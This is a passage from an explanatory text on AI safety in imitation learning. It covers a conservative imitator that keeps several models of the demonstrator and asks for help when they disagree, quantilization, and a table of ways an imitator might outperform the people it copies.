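*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, describes an imitator that works against the third step by keeping several plausible models of the demonstrator and giving each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model predicts a refund with 60% and an apology with 40%, and another predicts 20% and 80%, the imitator offers a refund 20% of the time, apologises 40% of the time and asks the clerk in the remaining 40%. As long as the true demonstrator is among these models, the imitator never overestimates an action, and the paper proves that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely and that requests for help become rarer. A quantilizer would have to keep these requests, because dropping them and rescaling the other probabilities could bring the overestimates back. In a simulated travel agency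 with about half a million possible demonstrators, the imitator asked for help about 490 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Real clerks are harder to imitate this way, because no list of programs is likely to contain an exact model of one. The designer must also set a threshold for which models count as plausible, based on the true model's starting weight, which nobody knows. If that weight is one in a million, the theorem's limit on requests exceeds 10²⁵, which is too high to be useful in practice. Simpler imitators that ask for help when several networks disagree have worked in experiments, but they lack the guarantee.

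### Going beyond every demonstrator

In the setting Zhang and colleagues study, plain imitation only matches the teachers' average, so it can't beat the best teacher. The table gives each source's prospects for doing better than that average.

| Source | Step it weakens | What it requires | Better than the best demonstrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with the same goal | Top actions are rare | A score that omits little they care about | Yes, by being more consistent |
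| Only the best demonstrations | Top actions are rare | Enough data after selection | Only by matching people's best work more regularly |
| New data where selection lands | Imitators are inaccurate on the rare | A target that stops moving | Yes, but coverage then lags behind |
| Varied situations | Imitators are inaccurate on the rare | Consistent, normal replies | Not by itself |
| A short list | Errors are overestimates | People who check every entry | Only if the score chooses better than people do |
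| An imitator that asks | Errors are overestimates | The true demonstrator among its models | No |

With the first two sources, an imitator can outdo people only by making people's own good choices more reliably, which may be enough for a help desk. *When to use quantilization* gives similar conditions: some fairly common actions must do much better than average, and doing slightly better than a person must be enough.

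If the goal requires actions that nobody has demonstrated, the imitator has to do something its teachers would not. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* points out that a model that copies people less accurately will try more new actions, and so may improve faster. Because the improvement then comes from the imitator's mistakes, a source of demonstrations that eliminated them would also eliminate the improvement. The developer therefore has to rely on the score, or on people's judgement of the results, to tell good new actions from bad ones.

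The remaining option is to improve the demonstrators. Song and colleagues' operators could hardly carry the tomatoes until they had the guardrails, and Go professionals found better moves after studying with programs. In both cases, rare actions became common among people, so an imitator can learn them from many examples. Improving demonstrators takes longer than selecting more strictly, and it is limited to actions that people can manage with the help of their tools.
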